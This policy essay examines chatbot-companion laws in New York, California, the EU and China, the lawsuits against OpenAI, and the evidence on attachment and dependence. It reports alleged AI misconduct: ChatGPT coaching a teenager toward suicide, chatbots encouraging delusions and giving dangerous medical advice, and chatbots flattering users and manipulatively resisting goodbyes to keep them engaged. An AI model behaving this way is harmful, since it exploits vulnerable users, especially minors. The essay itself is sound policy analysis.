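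These rules exist because a person who goes to a chatbot for comfort may mention suicidal thoughts there before telling anyone else. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of French families in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. The rules don't try to prevent people from becoming attached to chatbots.

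Referring someone in danger to help is sensible, but requiring chatbots to do so doesn't show that people act on the referrals. From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports can't include personal information about users, so researchers can't use them to learn what happened to the people a chatbot referred.

Ten of the twelve laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, also give minors extra protection. They generally require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content, rewards for prolonged use and emotional manipulation, and to provide parental controls. California's SB 243 was the first to include protections specifically for young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Connecticut's law is stricter than most because it forbids companies to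 offer minors a companion that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

Rules about sexual content do little about attachment. Tech Policy Press argues that the qualities that create emotional dependency, such as implied feelings and flattery, also appear in general-purpose assistants that don't offer sexual features. Georgia's duty to estimate users' ages has this weakness, because it applies only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features. Parental controls have a different weakness, because parents can't supervise use they don't know about. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26%.

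### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning and carrying out his death. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o features intended to foster psychological dependency. OpenAI announced new parental controls in September. In a November court filing, it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

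States have since sued OpenAI too, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on 14 October. The eight accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

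Some of these allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote, and others concern the relationship it encouraged. This difference matters for regulation because a good emergency procedure might stop a chatbot from giving a suicidal person dangerous information in their first conversation. But if months of reliance on a chatbot had cut someone off from other people, a hotline number would come very late.

Proving that a relationship caused harm is also harder. Transcripts can show that ChatGPT gave a particular answer, but not what the person would have done without it. People already in distress may also be more likely to talk to a chatbot. Character.AI's settlements did not determine whether its chatbots caused harm.

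### Limits on acting like a friend

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, restricts the chatbot's manner directly. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature. Several concern suicide, secrecy and sexual content, but half of the list covers behaviour that would seem ordinary in a friend:

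- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- raising the user's emotions unprompted
- using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session

The law covers almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. Adults are affected too, because a company must give every user the restricted version until it has checked their age, and it can't just take their word for it. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each.

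California's Adam's Law (text in CalMatters, 2026) has a similar list for minors. It adds simulated romance, claims to understand a child because of a "special or unique relationship", and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Companies must take "reasonable measures" against the behaviors on the list, assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, and later submit to independent audits. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot can't send notifications, and children can use it for no more than an hour at a time or two hours a day.

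The EU proposal sets a broader standard that would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). Members of the European Parliament had asked in 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agreed (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* instead sets a minimum age of 15 for opening accounts alone on certain social networks and video platforms, and regulates chatbots through its design rules.

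China bans companies from offering virtual partners or family members to minors. For users of all ages, it prohibits "excessively catering to users" and inducing emotional dependency, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to keep them talking.

The evidence behind these limits is uneven.

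| Behaviour | Where rules limit it | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming feelings or a special bond | New York, California, EU proposal | Warm models raised separation distress by 6 points out of 100 compared with cold ones |
| Flattery | New York, California, China | Warm models flatter more, but the trials didn't separate the effect of flattery from that of warmth |
| Using memories of earlier conversations | New York, California, EU proposal | Memory made little difference to attachment over 20 short conversations |
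| Long sessions | California, China (for minors) | Heavier users are more dependent, but the cause is unclear |
| Resisting a goodbye | New York, California, China | Manipulative replies kept people talking for up to about 80 seconds longer |

The evidence best supports the limits on warmth, though the trials involved adults and the new American and European rules mainly protect children. In the British trial, people became more attached to the moderately warm model than to the warmest one, which claimed lived experience. A company that removed only those claims might therefore make people more attached to its chatbot. New York's longer list makes this harder than a simple ban on claiming to be conscious would.

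The limits on memory have the weakest support and can make a chatbot less safe. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's rule may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. It could also bar the chatbot from using a mention of suicidal thoughts from the night before. California and the EU proposal both make exceptions for safety, but New York's list has none.

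There are other reasons to limit memory. It lets a company build a record of a child's most private worries, and harmful patterns may become stronger when a system keeps returning to them. Memory might also affect attachment more after a year than it did after a month. California's approach seems better suited to this uncertainty, since it turns memory off by default, lets a parent turn it on and exempts information needed for safety.

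Industry groups object that New York's wording is too vague. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says that companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools and that the law raises free-speech concerns. The worry about tutoring is plausible, because a chatbot tutor's comment such as "I think your second paragraph is stronger" is very like a personal opinion. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would count as encouragement or as flattery.

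It is also unclear whether one bad reply breaks the law. Even a well-designed language model will occasionally produce a reply it shouldn't. Suppose an assistant sends a million replies a day to minors in New York and flatters them in one reply out of 100,000. If a court treated each of those ten flattering replies as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $250,000 a day. A company might respond by making its assistant much colder than legislators intended, or refuse to serve minors at all.

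Supporters can answer that companies have had years to limit these features voluntarily. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the bill's sponsors wrote it with New York's attorney general, whose office will enforce it and can issue more detailed rules. The office could use those rules to settle whether a single sentence is enough.

Companies have been more supportive of weaker laws. OpenAI praised the signing of SB 243, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, whereas a coalition of trade associations opposed Adam's Law unless legislators amended it. Part of the reason may be that reminders cost little and barely change the product.

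### When does attachment become dependence?

A child who tells a chatbot about a bad day and feels better may be attached to it without being harmed. The EU proposal aims at dependency, so companies would have to predict which designs turn attachment into dependency. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message might pass a safety check, but over several months they could teach the child to go to the chatbot instead of to other people.

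Dependence appears only over time. Kirk and colleagues needed a month to detect a pattern that might indicate it, and the pattern was common even among users of cold models. A company that tested its chatbot only in single conversations before release would miss such a pattern. A longer test on children would raise an ethical problem, because the researchers would be waiting to see whether the children came to harm.

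Companies can test a chatbot more easily than they can test its users. They could run simulated conversations and score how often it claims feelings, flatters or discourages someone from leaving, much as Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for relationship-seeking. New York's list suits this kind of test. But a chatbot could pass and still attract dependent users. In the British trial, people came to rely on a model more when they discussed personal matters with it, even if it was cold.

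After release, companies can look for signs of dependence in their own data, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Regulators could ask outsiders to check the results. The EU proposal would require monitoring after release, though it exempts small companies from this duty.

China's rules already require companies to act when an adult shows signs of excessive dependence. But they prescribe a pop-up stating that the content is AI-generated, plus a notice after every two hours of continuous use. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo doubt that such reminders will work, and dependent users are the people most likely to find them upsetting.

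In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese legal analysis, 董 and 汪 (2026) also argue that the rules define vulnerable people too narrowly. The rules give special protection to minors and the elderly, which leaves out an isolated 40-year-old. 董 and 汪 propose considering a person's mental state. The evidence favours their proposal, because a desire for companionship seems to predict a strong response to a chatbot better than age does. However, companies would have to collect very sensitive information to identify people with that desire.

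### Taking support away from lonely people

Critics of these restrictions worry about people who have little other support, and some of their evidence is serious. One man credited Xiaoice with stopping him from killing himself, and teenagers said companion chatbots helped them cope. A short conversation with a companion chatbot can also make people feel less lonely for a while.

Longer studies are less encouraging. People who used a warm model for four weeks ended up no less lonely than people who used a cold one, and people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. These results are averages for adults, most of whom were probably not isolated, so a small group could still benefit a great deal. But the results suggest that limiting a chatbot's warmth would not make most users lonelier.

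Most of the new limits also still let a chatbot listen to a teenager, answer kindly and suggest someone to call. Many Woebot users felt respected and cared about by a program that mainly led them through exercises, so a chatbot doesn't have to imitate a partner to be supportive. Lonely users lose almost nothing when a chatbot is barred from trying to keep them talking after they say goodbye. The objection that limits deprive users of support has more force against bans on whole kinds of companion. It also has more force against New York's restriction on asking about emotions, because a withdrawn child may not raise the subject first.

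The concern about harm to users is strongest when a change is sudden. Replika's users suffered when their companions turned cold overnight, and a law can cause similar distress. Several Chinese companies closed their services when the new rules arrived, and their users mourned. China requires companies to give notice, where possible, before closing a service and to let users copy their chat history, but Latham & Watkins' account mentions no similar duty when a company changes a companion's personality. Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before any major update. The assessment could consider the distress an update might cause a child, though the law doesn't mention this.

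New York's law takes effect on 1 January, 65 days after Hochul signed it, and doesn't require companies to warn users. A 15-year-old who has confided in the same chatbot for a year may find that day that it no longer asks how she is or mentions anything personal she has told it. Lawmakers could have applied the rules to new users first and phased them in for existing ones, as Luka did when it restored erotic roleplay only for people who had already joined. But that would have left the most attached children using the features lawmakers consider unsafe.
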